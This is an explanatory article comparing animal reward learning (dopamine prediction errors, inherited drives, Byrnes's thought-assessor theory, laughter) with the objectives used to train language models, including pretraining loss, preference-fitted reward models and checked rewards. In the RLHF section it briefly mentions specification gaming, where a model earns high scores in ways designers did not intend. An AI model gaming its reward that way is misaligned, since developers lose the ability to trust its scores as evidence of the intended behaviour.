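# Biological reward systems as a model for artificial agents: survival, emotion and reproduction compared with current training objectives

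## What do reward, value and fitness mean?

Animals and some computer programs learn in much the same way: they act, something good or bad follows, and they become more or less likely to act like that again. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning. They represent the good or bad consequence as a number, the reward, which an algorithm uses to change the learner's behavior. Animals inherit most of the rules that make food rewarding and burns punishing, whereas engineers write a program's reward rule or fit it to people's judgments of what the program has done. Some researchers have given artificial agents rewards modeled on hunger, fear, curiosity or reproduction. Judging these attempts requires distinguishing between concepts that people confuse in ordinary speech, especially reward, value, goal and fitness.

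### Agents, rewards and values

An agent is anything that senses its situation, or state, and chooses actions that change it. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The rat's state is its place in the maze and what it can see and smell there, and its actions are stepping forward, stepping back and turning at a junction. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield) gives the example of a program that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The program's state is the picture on the screen, and its actions are the moves of the joystick. Each agent has a policy, which is its way of choosing an action in each state.

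The reward function is the rule that sets how much reward each situation yields. For the game-playing program, a researcher can write it in one line, as the number of points the last move added to the score. The program receives this number directly, through a channel that carries nothing else, whereas a person playing the same game sees the score as digits on a screen and has to care about them. Nobody wrote a reward function for the rat, so suppose that a step with food in its mouth yields 1 and any other step yields 0.

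A rat that looked only to the next reward would get nowhere, since almost every step in a maze yields nothing. What matters to it is the discounted return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, food that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. A wrong turn that delays the food by ten steps reduces this to about 0.28.

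The agent cannot see its future return, so it estimates it with a value function, V. For each state, V estimates how much discounted reward the agent will collect from there on if it behaves as it usually does. A state's value can therefore differ from its immediate reward. The last junction before the food has a high value even though it yields no reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet at the end of a corridor full of ghosts yields points, but the corridor may still have a low value because the game is about to end.

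Value estimates also solve a problem for the rat that Schultz and his coauthors describe. A wrong turn may not lead to a dead end until many steps later, and by then the rat cannot tell which of its many choices was the mistake. If the rat has a decent estimate for each place, the estimate drops as soon as it turns the wrong way, and it can learn from the drop.

### Learning from the error

The quantity that drives this learning is the reward prediction error, δ (delta):

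δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this formula s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, and r is the reward it collected on the way. The first two terms add up what the agent got and what it now expects. The last term is what it had expected before. The agent then corrects its old estimate by some fraction of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The fraction α (alpha) is the learning rate. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced this method in the 1980s and called it temporal-difference learning because it compares estimates at successive moments. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts that they were extending a model from animal psychology.

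Suppose a light comes on, a drop of juice worth 1 follows, and the trial ends, so there is no later reward and V(s′) is 0. The learning rate is 0.5. On the fourth trial, the juice does not arrive.

| Trial | V(light) before | Reward | Error δ | V(light) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

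The same juice produces a smaller prediction error each time, because the animal expects more of it. By the fourth trial, leaving the juice out produces a negative error.

Each trial also has a second error, not shown in the table, when the light comes on. The animal passes from waiting to seeing the light without receiving a reward, so the error is γV(light) − V(waiting). If lights are rare and come without warning, V(waiting) stays near 0. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, this error is 0 on the first trial and 0.875 on the fourth. So over training, the positive error moves from the juice to the light that predicts it.

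The rule also accounts for blocking, an effect Leon Kamin first found in rats. A rat learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food follows the pair just as reliably, but the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. According to the rule, this happens because the light already fully predicts the food, so δ is about 0 and there is almost no error to learn from. If animals merely linked things that occur close together in time, the rat should have learned about both.

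### The dopamine evidence

Dopamine is a chemical that certain cells deep in the brain release onto other cells. In the experiments that Schultz and colleagues interpreted in 1997, researchers recorded single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. A monkey got a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired the burst after the light instead of after the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light, even though nothing in between marked the time. In a related experiment, the neurons again fired a burst after the juice when it came half a second early or late.

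The living neurons behaved almost as in the worked example, which helps explain why the finding made such an impression. The match had limits from the start. Only 55 to 80 percent of the neurons responded this way. New and surprising objects also set off bursts the first few times they were presented, and unpleasant events, such as a puff of air on the hand, did not produce these bursts.

Recordings of this kind establish a correlation. Steinberg and colleagues later used blocking to test for causation, in a study that Dudhabhate and Costa call an "instant classic". They switched on rats' dopamine neurons with light, and the rats learned about a cue that blocking would otherwise have kept them from learning about. The stimulation had in effect supplied an error where the formula has none.

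Since then the picture has become more detailed and less settled. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found that dopamine neurons in mice have different discount factors, with some tracking immediate rewards and others tracking rewards much further in the future. Masset told Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology that researchers had previously taken this spread for noise. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, used pulses and ramps of light to stimulate one class of neurons upstream of the dopamine cells in untrained mice. The dopamine cells responded roughly to the change in their input, as δ requires, so the wiring for the subtraction seems to be in place before any learning. From these responses, the team estimated a discount factor of about 0.53 per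 second.

The main rival theory, which Huijeong Jeong and her colleagues put forward in 2022, holds that an animal learns by looking back from a reward to whatever came before it, as The Transmitter explains. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the two accounts against each other in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Their mice learned that one odor preceded water three times out of four, and then received extra water between those trials. In one group the extra water came unannounced, and the mice licked less at the original odor and their dopamine response to it fell. In the other group another odor announced the extra water, and licking held up and the dopamine response fell less. The formula explains this difference, because unannounced water raises V(waiting) and so makes the step up to V(odor) smaller. The difference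 is harder to explain by looking back from the rewards, because the original odor preceded the same share of them in both groups. In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the backward-looking theory by arguing that mice may lump together odors that precede the same water. When another odor announced the extra water, every drop would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, and the old association would survive.

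The learning rate poses a harder problem for the standard account. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) paired a brief tone with sugar water every minute for some mice and every ten minutes for others. The first group needed about 94 pairings to learn and the second about 9, so the total training time was about the same. The learning rate α is a free parameter in the update rule, so it can be set in proportion to the gap between rewards, but the theory gives no reason to do so. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that dopamine activity reflects how the animal is moving and performing rather than what it is learning. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference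 account considerably or to give it up.

The update rule works in programs regardless of how mice learn, but this uncertainty limits what anyone can infer from biology. It seems well established that animals learn when outcomes differ from their expectations, and that dopamine plays a part. The stronger claim that the brain runs this particular algorithm remains in dispute.

### Selection across generations, learning within a life

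The formula takes the reward r as given, which is reasonable for the Ms. Pac-Man program because someone supplied it. Animals in nature receive no such reward. The taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace is a sensation like any other, and the animal itself has to assign it a good or bad value. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

The usual view is that the reward function is a product of evolution. On this view, natural selection and learning are both processes of improvement, but they work on very different timescales. Natural selection acts on fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, over whole lives. No organism receives its fitness as a signal. Learning uses reward, many times an hour within a single life, to change the animal's values and policy, while the inherited reward function stays more or less the same.

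Two hypothetical lineages of fruit-eating animals have the same learning rule, but a sweet taste yields a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Animals in the first lineage soon learn which trees bear ripe fruit, while those in the second wander about. If fruit gets an animal through the lean season, the first lineage leaves more young, and after enough generations nearly every animal finds sweetness rewarding. The young inherit the reward for sweetness, but each has to learn for itself where the fruit trees are.

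In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone argues that selection did not produce animals that simply find survival and offspring rewarding because those rewards would come too late. By the time an animal could learn from them, it would be dead or already failing to mate. At the discount rate that Campbell and colleagues estimated, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than a five-hundredth of an immediate one, and a litter of young is weeks away. Even if other neurons discount less steeply, animals need other rewards in the meantime. Marblestone thinks these intermediate rewards include food and warmth, as well as play and exploration, which build skills that are useful only later. Much of the inherited machinery that produces these rewards lies in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

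Juechems and Summerfield accept that inherited mechanisms of this sort exist for needs such as hunger, but they doubt that these can explain everything people value. A hamburger is worth more to a hungry person than to a full one, and a reward function can account for that by taking the state of the body as an input. It is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian. A moral conviction is much harder to treat as just another fact about the environment that an inherited rule responds to.

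### Sweetness, sugar and health

A vegetarian may enjoy the smell of a hamburger and still never order one. Cases like this are common, and sugar provides convenient examples.

Sugar supplies energy, and in ripe fruit a sweet taste is a fairly reliable sign of sugar. The inherited reward attaches to the taste because that is what the tongue can detect, so a calorie-free sweetener produces the reward without supplying energy. Value attaches to whatever predicts the taste. The sight of a bakery has value to someone who has eaten there before, even though seeing it doesn't produce a sweet taste. If the bakery closes down, the sight of it keeps that value until the person's next visit.

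How strongly an animal pursues sugar can also change without new learning. Juechems and Summerfield describe a psychological theory, incentive salience, that separates liking from wanting. Sugar tastes good whether or not the animal is hungry, but hunger makes the animal want it more. Consistent with this, animals approach food faster or slower as soon as their hunger changes, whatever their earlier training.

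A goal, by contrast, is the outcome an agent is trying to bring about. A person with diabetes may have the goal of keeping her blood sugar down even though cake still tastes good to her. Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. Reward here does not mean pleasure. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training for a later achievement. If Sutton is right, there is some reward function whose maximization amounts to keeping one's blood sugar down. But it may not be the reward function under which the person with diabetes has been learning since birth, and her liking for cake suggests that it is not.

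Fitness is an animal's success in leaving descendants, which is different from the health of its body. When sugar was scarce, seeking out sweet food probably improved both. A lifetime of plentiful sugar can ruin a person's health but may barely reduce her fitness if the damage comes after her children have grown up.

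## What does the brain reward, and how can inherited circuits respond to learned ideas?

Animals detect rewards such as juice, sugar and warmth through their senses. People also work for things that no sense organ detects, such as a colleague's good opinion, and if the reward function is inherited, it has to account for these too. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed how it might do so, and Adam Marblestone has taken up the proposal. It makes claims about which brain regions supply rewards and how those regions come to respond to learned ideas.

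### Learning and steering

In *Two subsystems* (2022), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, whose regions learn from scratch, and a steering subsystem, whose regions do not. Much like a neural network with random settings, the learning regions produce nothing useful at the start of life and improve only with experience. They include the cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain), the hippocampus, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum, and they take up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify its circuits in much more detail.

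Byrnes compares those circuits to business logic, the code in which programmers spell out special cases one by one, such as which form a company must attach to its tax return in each state. For example, when the body is short of food, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus produces the feeling of hunger and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. These neurons also lower fertility, slow growth and dull pain.

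Rewards are the most important signals that pass from the steering subsystem to the learning subsystem. Other signals correct predictions, redirect attention or change the rate of learning. Byrnes thinks differences in reward explain how a human cortex and a squirrel cortex can run similar learning algorithms and end up with such different skills. In his simplified example, the human brainstem rewards high social standing and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in the fall. The steering subsystem can also act without any learning. Mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead, as a diving bird does. A mouse might be killed before it could learn this response by trial and error.

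A circuit like that needs its own access to the senses. The visual cortex learns its patterns during life, so genes cannot specify a connection to the neurons that may come to represent expanding dark shapes. In mammals, a separate visual center in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, detects these shapes. Taste and smell also have two routes. Even in fruit flies, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, where the fly forms associations, and to the lateral horn, which Byrnes assigns to the steering side.

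Byrnes's long list of drives in the human steering subsystem includes hunger, pain, disgust, fear of spiders and probably curiosity, along with the social instincts behind love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of justice. He warns against reading these words too literally, because we shouldn't expect one inherited circuit for each English word. The list leaves out wanting to get out of debt, which is a goal that arises when the drives interact with what a person has learned about money.

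In Byrnes's account, both subsystems are ancient. The account somewhat resembles the "lizard brain" of popular psychology, the oldest of three layers that were supposedly added one after another during evolution, but Byrnes agrees that this theory is wrong. The earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers. Species differ in the relative size of the two subsystems. The telencephalon, which roughly matches the cortex and striatum, makes up 87 percent of brain volume in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 51 percent in chickens and 22 percent in frogs.

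### Counting cell types

Anatomical evidence for the division comes from catalogs of brain cells. Researchers read which genes are active in each of millions of single cells, sort the cells into types and map where each type lies. In 2023 several teams published the first such atlases of the whole mouse brain, which Chen and Macosko (2026) review in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. The atlases show the greatest variety of cell types deep in the brain, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. The cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus mostly repeat the same few types with small local variations. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the most varied region, and one estimate gave it as many as 1,000 types.

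Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law:

T = cNᵏ

Here N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of types among them, and c is a constant. The exponent k is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. If the exponents were 0.2 and 1.2, a region with ten times as many neurons as another would have about 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem. With an exponent above 1, larger regions have fewer neurons per type on average, which cannot continue indefinitely because each type needs at least one neuron. So the formula is better read as a description of regions in existing brains than as a law that holds at any size.

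Their explanation is that the learning subsystem gains capacity by adding copies of a standard unit, as engineers do when they enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code. This would help explain how the cortex of human ancestors could double in size relative to that of chimpanzees in only six million years. The steering subsystem handles many unrelated problems, and each new one needs its own cells. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel asked Marblestone why a new reward should require a new type of cell. Marblestone answered that neurons in an inborn circuit must connect to the right partners without learning, most likely by carrying matching proteins on their surfaces. Cells that carry different proteins count as different types.

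The atlases fit the idea that genes specify the deep regions in more detail than the cortex, but give less support to the idea that the extra detail computes rewards. Chen and Macosko's own example of complexity is swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit activates dozens of muscles in sequence while keeping food out of the airway, and none of this need involve a reward. The thalamus also fits their scheme poorly, since it is one of the most varied regions and they assign it to neither subsystem.

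The interpretation by Chen's group is not independent support for Byrnes either, because the group credits him with inspiring the subsystem concept and helping during the writing. It also thanks Marblestone for conversations. When Marblestone cites the cell counts in the theory's favor in Asterisk, he is drawing on the group's work. The counts themselves are independent of Byrnes, because several teams arrived at them while cataloging cells.

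Experiments that activate particular cells bear more directly on reward. Chen and Macosko list rodent studies in which stimulating specific groups of cells produced thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea and something like the experience of social isolation. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame, extreme generosity or déjà vu. These results show that activity in a particular place can be enough to produce a drive or a feeling, but not that the brain normally computes it there. In the air hunger study, for instance, the stimulated cells were sensory neurons of the vagus nerve, which carry signals from the body to the brainstem. The human cases are single patients, and an electrode affects many kinds of cell at once.

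Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and a change in social rank can all alter the relative strength of the drives. They liken this to updating a variable in a program whose rules stay the same.

### The grounding problem

Suppose an acquaintance named Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks her listener is stupid, and the listener immediately feels hurt. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) uses this example to show how hard it is to connect an inherited circuit to learned ideas. The listener's understanding of Rita, of politics and of what people imply consists of learned patterns of activity in the cortex. Those patterns somehow have to trigger the inherited circuit that makes contempt unpleasant, which is in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

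Genes cannot wire the two together in advance, because Rita did not exist when the listener's brain was forming, and the neurons that came to represent her would probably differ in another listener. Saying that the brain learns the connection is not enough of an explanation either. A learning algorithm needs a signal that marks when it was right, and we would still have to explain where in the brain a signal meaning "that was an insult" could come from.

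Marblestone gives an example of the same difficulty in Asterisk. He would feel ashamed if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, even though his steering subsystem has no representation of scientists or professional respect. He links this to the symbol grounding problem, cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how abstract symbols become connected to what they stand for.

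The problem is this severe only because Byrnes assumes that the learning subsystem starts from scratch. If the cortex came with a few inborn concepts, genes could attach rewards to those directly. Byrnes admits that the problem may have no solution, in which case he would have to give up the assumption.

### The unseen spider

Byrnes proposes that part of the learning subsystem learns to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. His example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) is a person who flinches when she sees a spider, and also when she only hears that one is behind her. An inherited spider detector can't explain the second flinch, because she hasn't seen the spider.

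The process begins with a real spider. When something small and dark skitters across the floor, a person's superior colliculus detects the movement, and the steering subsystem triggers a flinch, a faster heartbeat and a negative reward. It also draws her attention to the spot. If she was daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the daydream stops and her cortex starts processing the spider.

Meanwhile a small group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives input from the cortex and predicts the flinch. Marblestone described it to Patel as a classifier for the question "Am I about to flinch?" Whether or not the flinch comes, the difference between outcome and prediction adjusts the classifier's connections. Cortical neurons gain influence over the classifier if they were active just before flinches and lose it if they were active at other times. Byrnes calls such a classifier a thought assessor.

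A simple version of the rule shows how it can pick out the right idea. Give each idea a weight w, and let the prediction p be the sum of the weights of the ideas now in mind. Let s be 1 if the person flinches and 0 if she doesn't. After each event, the weight of every active idea changes by

Δw = α(s − p)

where α is again a learning rate, here 0.2. In this invented history, the first spider appears on an old exercise bike.

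| Event | Prediction p | Flinch s | Weight of "spider" after | Weight of "exercise bike" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider on a bike in the basement | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Spider in the garden | 0.20 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Bike at the gym | 0.20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Spider in the bath | 0.36 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Bike at the gym again | 0.16 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

If a friend mentions a spider behind her, the idea of a spider becomes active and the prediction is 0.49, even though she has not seen one. The genes had to supply a crude detector, a reaction and a learner that predicts the reaction, but they did not have to specify which neurons would stand for "spider".

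A critic pointed out to Byrnes that many things are in a person's mind when a spider appears, so his theory seems to predict that she will come to fear all of them, including exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that attention keeps the spider at the center of her thoughts while she is learning. He partly agreed, though, and thinks the bike does become slightly alarming, usually too slightly to notice, and that later encounters with harmless bikes undo the effect.

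In the last step, the prediction travels back to the steering subsystem, which can respond as if the event had occurred. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* calls the result "a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy". This explains the shudder at an unseen spider, but it also seems to imply that the fear should never fade, because a prediction that causes its own outcome should never be proved wrong. Byrnes's sketch of how small children get used to strangers suggests how the fear could fade. The first time an unfamiliar adult comes close, an inborn reaction makes the child afraid, and the predictor learns to expect fear. Then the adult stays and plays, and nothing bad happens. Other inherited circuits now favor calm, so the steering subsystem overrides the prediction, and the predictor learns from the error. Byrnes offers this as an exercise in applying the theory and doesn't insist that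 children's brains work that way.

According to Asterisk, there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, each tied to a different innate signal, such as the onset of goosebumps, tears or flight. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, roughly as the value function V does. The steering subsystem can then use the predictions when it computes rewards, so a thought could be rewarding in itself.

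The same procedure could find the neurons for "friend". Marblestone told Patel that these would be the neurons that predict the steering subsystem's rough signs of friendliness. Whatever the cortex has learned about a person becomes linked to the inborn reaction if it helps predict that reaction. The respected colleague is harder to explain, because shame in front of him depends on what he seems to feel. Byrnes proposes a further mechanism for registering other people's apparent feelings, which he uses to explain why sympathy and approval might be rewarding. He is much less sure of this mechanism. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he calls the inborn detectors and the predictors "rock-solid in my mind", but describes his specific social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best.

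### Why people laugh

Laughter is a good test for the theory because its triggers range from tickling to irony. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play. Young animals practice fighting and fleeing on each other, and a play-fight can turn into a real one unless both sides show that they are playing. Dogs bow, and rats give ultrasonic chirps when they play or when an experimenter tickles them. *The Naturalistic Approach to Laughter in Humans and Other Animals* also holds that laughter mainly strengthens social bonds and signals good intentions during play, so this part of the argument does not rest on Byrnes.

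In *A Theory of Laughter* (2023), Byrnes adds a rule that an inherited circuit could follow. The circuit would trigger laughter when there is some evidence of danger, stronger evidence of safety, and company. Tickling fits this rule well. A touch on the front of the neck is startling because an attack there could kill, but the hand belongs to a friend. People can't tickle themselves because their own touch doesn't startle them. If the tickling becomes too intense, the danger signal outweighs the sense of safety and the fun stops.

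The rule refers only to signals that the steering subsystem already has, not to jokes. As a child learns which situations are embarrassing, confusing or forbidden, the thought assessors come to produce a mild version of the danger signal when the child thinks of them, while trust in the people present supplies the safety signal. Conversation can then trigger the same circuit as tickling. The psychologist Robert Provine found that only 10 to 20 percent of the remarks that people laughed at in ordinary conversation were remotely funny. A typical remark that drew laughter was "I'll see you guys later!" This finding fits a theory in which laughter is a response to slight social tension among friends better than one in which it is a response to humor.

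The rule is hard to refute, however, because slight tension is easy to find in almost any conversation. Byrnes expects critics to bring counterexamples and expects to explain them away by saying the rule is simplified. He concedes that critics could then fairly call it unfalsifiable. Finding the circuit would settle the matter. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that researchers have found it in tickled rats, but Byrnes says he cannot identify the neurons and suspects that nobody has studied them yet.

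### Songbirds, flies and mice

If the theory is right, rewards should sometimes depend on what an animal has learned, and different learned predictions should have separate teaching signals. Marblestone gives an example of each in an Asterisk essay.

A young songbird memorizes an older tutor's song and then practices it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. The bird's brain computes this reward by comparing what it hears with what it has learned, so the reward requires neither food nor another bird's presence. The signal is strong when the bird practices alone and stops when it sings to a mate.

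This is good evidence that a brain can build learned material into its rewards, but weaker evidence for thought assessors. The bird compares its song with a stored memory, which is different from a predictor trained on inborn reactions. Marblestone says only that the songbird's brain builds "something like" a thought assessor.

Fruit flies come closer to the proposed design. A fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends its signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body. Marblestone told Patel that a specific dopamine signal can train one group of cells to link a sensation with food and another to link it with harm. The fly therefore has several predictors with several training signals, as Byrnes's theory requires, and researchers have mapped its wiring completely. But flies learn about things like odors, so evidence from them cannot show whether the design also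 works for ideas as abstract as professional respect.

In mice, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and company more attractive afterward. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found other hypothalamic neurons that combine an animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. Both results support the claim that the steering subsystem contains social drives, but they provide little evidence about how those drives would connect to concepts in the cortex.

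That connection is the least tested part of the theory. Nobody has yet recorded from a neuron in a mammal and shown that it learned to predict an inborn social reaction from an abstract idea. As a first step, Byrnes proposes finding the brainstem cells that detect faces, tracing where their signals go, and studying each target in turn. He also hopes for a complete wiring map of the mouse brain within years. Marblestone expects the work to require large brain-mapping projects. He told Patel that the theory is "very speculative" and does not easily lead to a next experiment that a graduate student could publish.

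### Is there an inherited reward function at all?

Juechems and Summerfield doubt that inherited mechanisms explain everything people value. They propose that much of the standard for reward is learned, as people acquire new setpoints for quantities such as financial security, moral worth or professional status. They argue that moving toward a setpoint is rewarding in the same way that drinking is to a thirsty animal. They point out that people will work tirelessly to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain when finishing seems to be the only reward, and will even complete a project that they know will leave them worse off. Reinforcement learning usually treats a goal as a by-product of maximizing reward, whereas Juechems and Summerfield treat it as part of what the brain computes.

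Byrnes could reply that the summit attracts the climber because her thought assessors predict something innately rewarding there, such as other people's admiration. In that case, if the admiration never came, the assessors should gradually correct their prediction and the mountain should lose its appeal, whereas a learned setpoint could keep attracting her for life. This difference would be hard to test in people, because a climber can imagine admiration even when she receives none.

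Other neuroscientists doubt that the brain assigns value in this way. In 2021 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the evidence for neurons that put all options on a common scale of value is weak, and that animals could choose well by learning directly what to do. Their argument challenges the value function more than the reward function, since learning what to do still requires some feedback. Karl Friston goes further and describes behavior without reward. In his theory, active inference, an organism has built-in expectations about the states it will occupy, such as a body temperature near 37°C, and acts to make them come true.

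How much this changes is debatable. An inherited expectation of being at 37 degrees works much like an inherited reward for it, and genes would have as much trouble specifying an expectation of being respected as a reward for being respected. A practical objection was that, when Juechems and Summerfield wrote, artificial agents that only gathered information or reduced surprise had not produced complex behavior in changing environments that resemble nature.

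Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, starts from the same problem as Byrnes. In a 2022 essay, he argued that genes cannot specify human values directly, because those values concern learned concepts, such as death or family, and genes cannot encode where in the brain these concepts will form. This argument doesn't rule out thought assessors, because they shape values indirectly. Turner and Byrnes still disagree about how much must be inherited. Turner thinks fairly crude rewards, combined with learning, could produce most of what people care about, while Byrnes thinks human social life requires many specialized circuits.

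The mouse experiments support Byrnes's view on loneliness and mating. There is no comparable evidence for guilt or loyalty in humans, partly because the hypothalamus is so small and so deep in the brain that ordinary scanners can barely detect it.

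## How do the objectives used to train today's AI differ from innate drives?

Researchers have to infer what the brain rewards, but they can look up an artificial agent's objective because engineers either wrote it or fitted it to data. The most capable agents of 2026 are large language models, networks that produce text and can use it to run programs and operate other software. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a book still being revised in November 2026, describes how developers train them. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on example answers, on people's preferences and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. These kinds of training have different objectives, and not all of them use reward in the strict sense.

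### Predicting the next token

A token is a word or a piece of a word, such as "learn" or "-ing". Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the first stage, pretraining, the learning algorithm looks up which token really came next and computes a loss, a number that it tries to make small:

loss = −log p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the text "The rat ran through the" continues with "maze". If the model gave "maze" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If it gave "maze" only 0.01, the loss is 4.61. The algorithm adjusts the network's connections to reduce the average loss. Meta's Llama 3 was trained this way on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). Its vocabulary has 128,000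 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of about 11.8 on every token.

A rat that finds food at the end of a maze can learn only that something it did worked, whereas a language model's training algorithm gets the right answer, the next token. The model's predictions also have no effect on the text, so they have no consequences to reward. The closest counterpart in an animal is probably the cortex's learning by prediction, which is separate from any drive. Marblestone told Patel that each area of the cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part. A language model is built to predict only forward, although it can learn to fill a gap in the middle of a sentence.

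Byrnes describes an odd consequence of pretraining in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). When a model learns that people write a certain word in a certain context, it becomes disposed to write that word there itself. It can therefore pick up human manners without any drive that makes them rewarding. People, by contrast, can observe a behavior without taking it up. Someone who sees a neighbor skateboarding learns what skateboarding looks like, but she will try it only if something makes her want to, which is more likely if she admires the neighbor than if she despises him.

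Training a model only to predict text produces a poor assistant. When Lambert gave a pretrained version of Llama 3.1 the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, followed by rambling text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore continue with instruction tuning, which applies the same loss to examples of good answers. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that this loss usually counts only errors in predicting the answer, not the user's words.

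### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Many qualities of a good answer are easier to recognize than to define. To capture them, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air scatters blue light more than light of longer wavelengths, and the other says that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. The scores have to predict the choices through this formula:

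P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function of the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The loss is again −log p, where p is now the probability of the person's choice. If she preferred A and the model scored A at 1 and B at 2, p is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, and once A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31.

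Economists and psychologists used this formula long before anyone applied it to language models. It can be derived by assuming that each person's judgment is the true score plus random noise of a particular shape, and Lambert calls it a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result. A score of 5 therefore means that an answer is better than one that scored 4, not that it is good, whereas pain is bad without being compared to anything.

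The reward model then takes over from the people. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behavior:

objective = average reward − β × drift

Drift is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and β sets the weight of the drift penalty. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best possible result of this trade-off makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. Suppose that before training the model gives answer A 20 percent of the time and answer B 80 percent, and that A scores 1 point higher. Training then raises A's share to 40 percent if β is 1, or to 93 percent if β is 0.25. A heavier penalty limits specification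 gaming, in which the model earns high scores in ways the designers did not intend.

In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto compared the rewards in reinforcement learning to primary rewards, which evolution hard-wired into animals. Lambert quotes them in *The Nature of Preferences* to show that the comparison fits reward models badly. The mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward, but people's preferences shift with experience, with how a screen presents the options, and even while they label a long series of examples. Evolution also had many generations to remove drives that misled animals, whereas a reward model may be only a few months old.

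### Checking answers by computer or by written criteria

For some problems nobody needs to ask for a preference. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a formal proof either satisfies a proof checker or doesn't:

r = 1 if the answer passes the check, and 0 if it fails

Lambert describes this as the newest kind of post-training. In a simplified version of one common algorithm, the model attempts the same problem eight times. If two attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The passing attempts are 0.75 above the average and become more likely, while the failing ones are 0.25 below it and become less likely. The average plays much the same role here as the expectation does in the reward prediction error.

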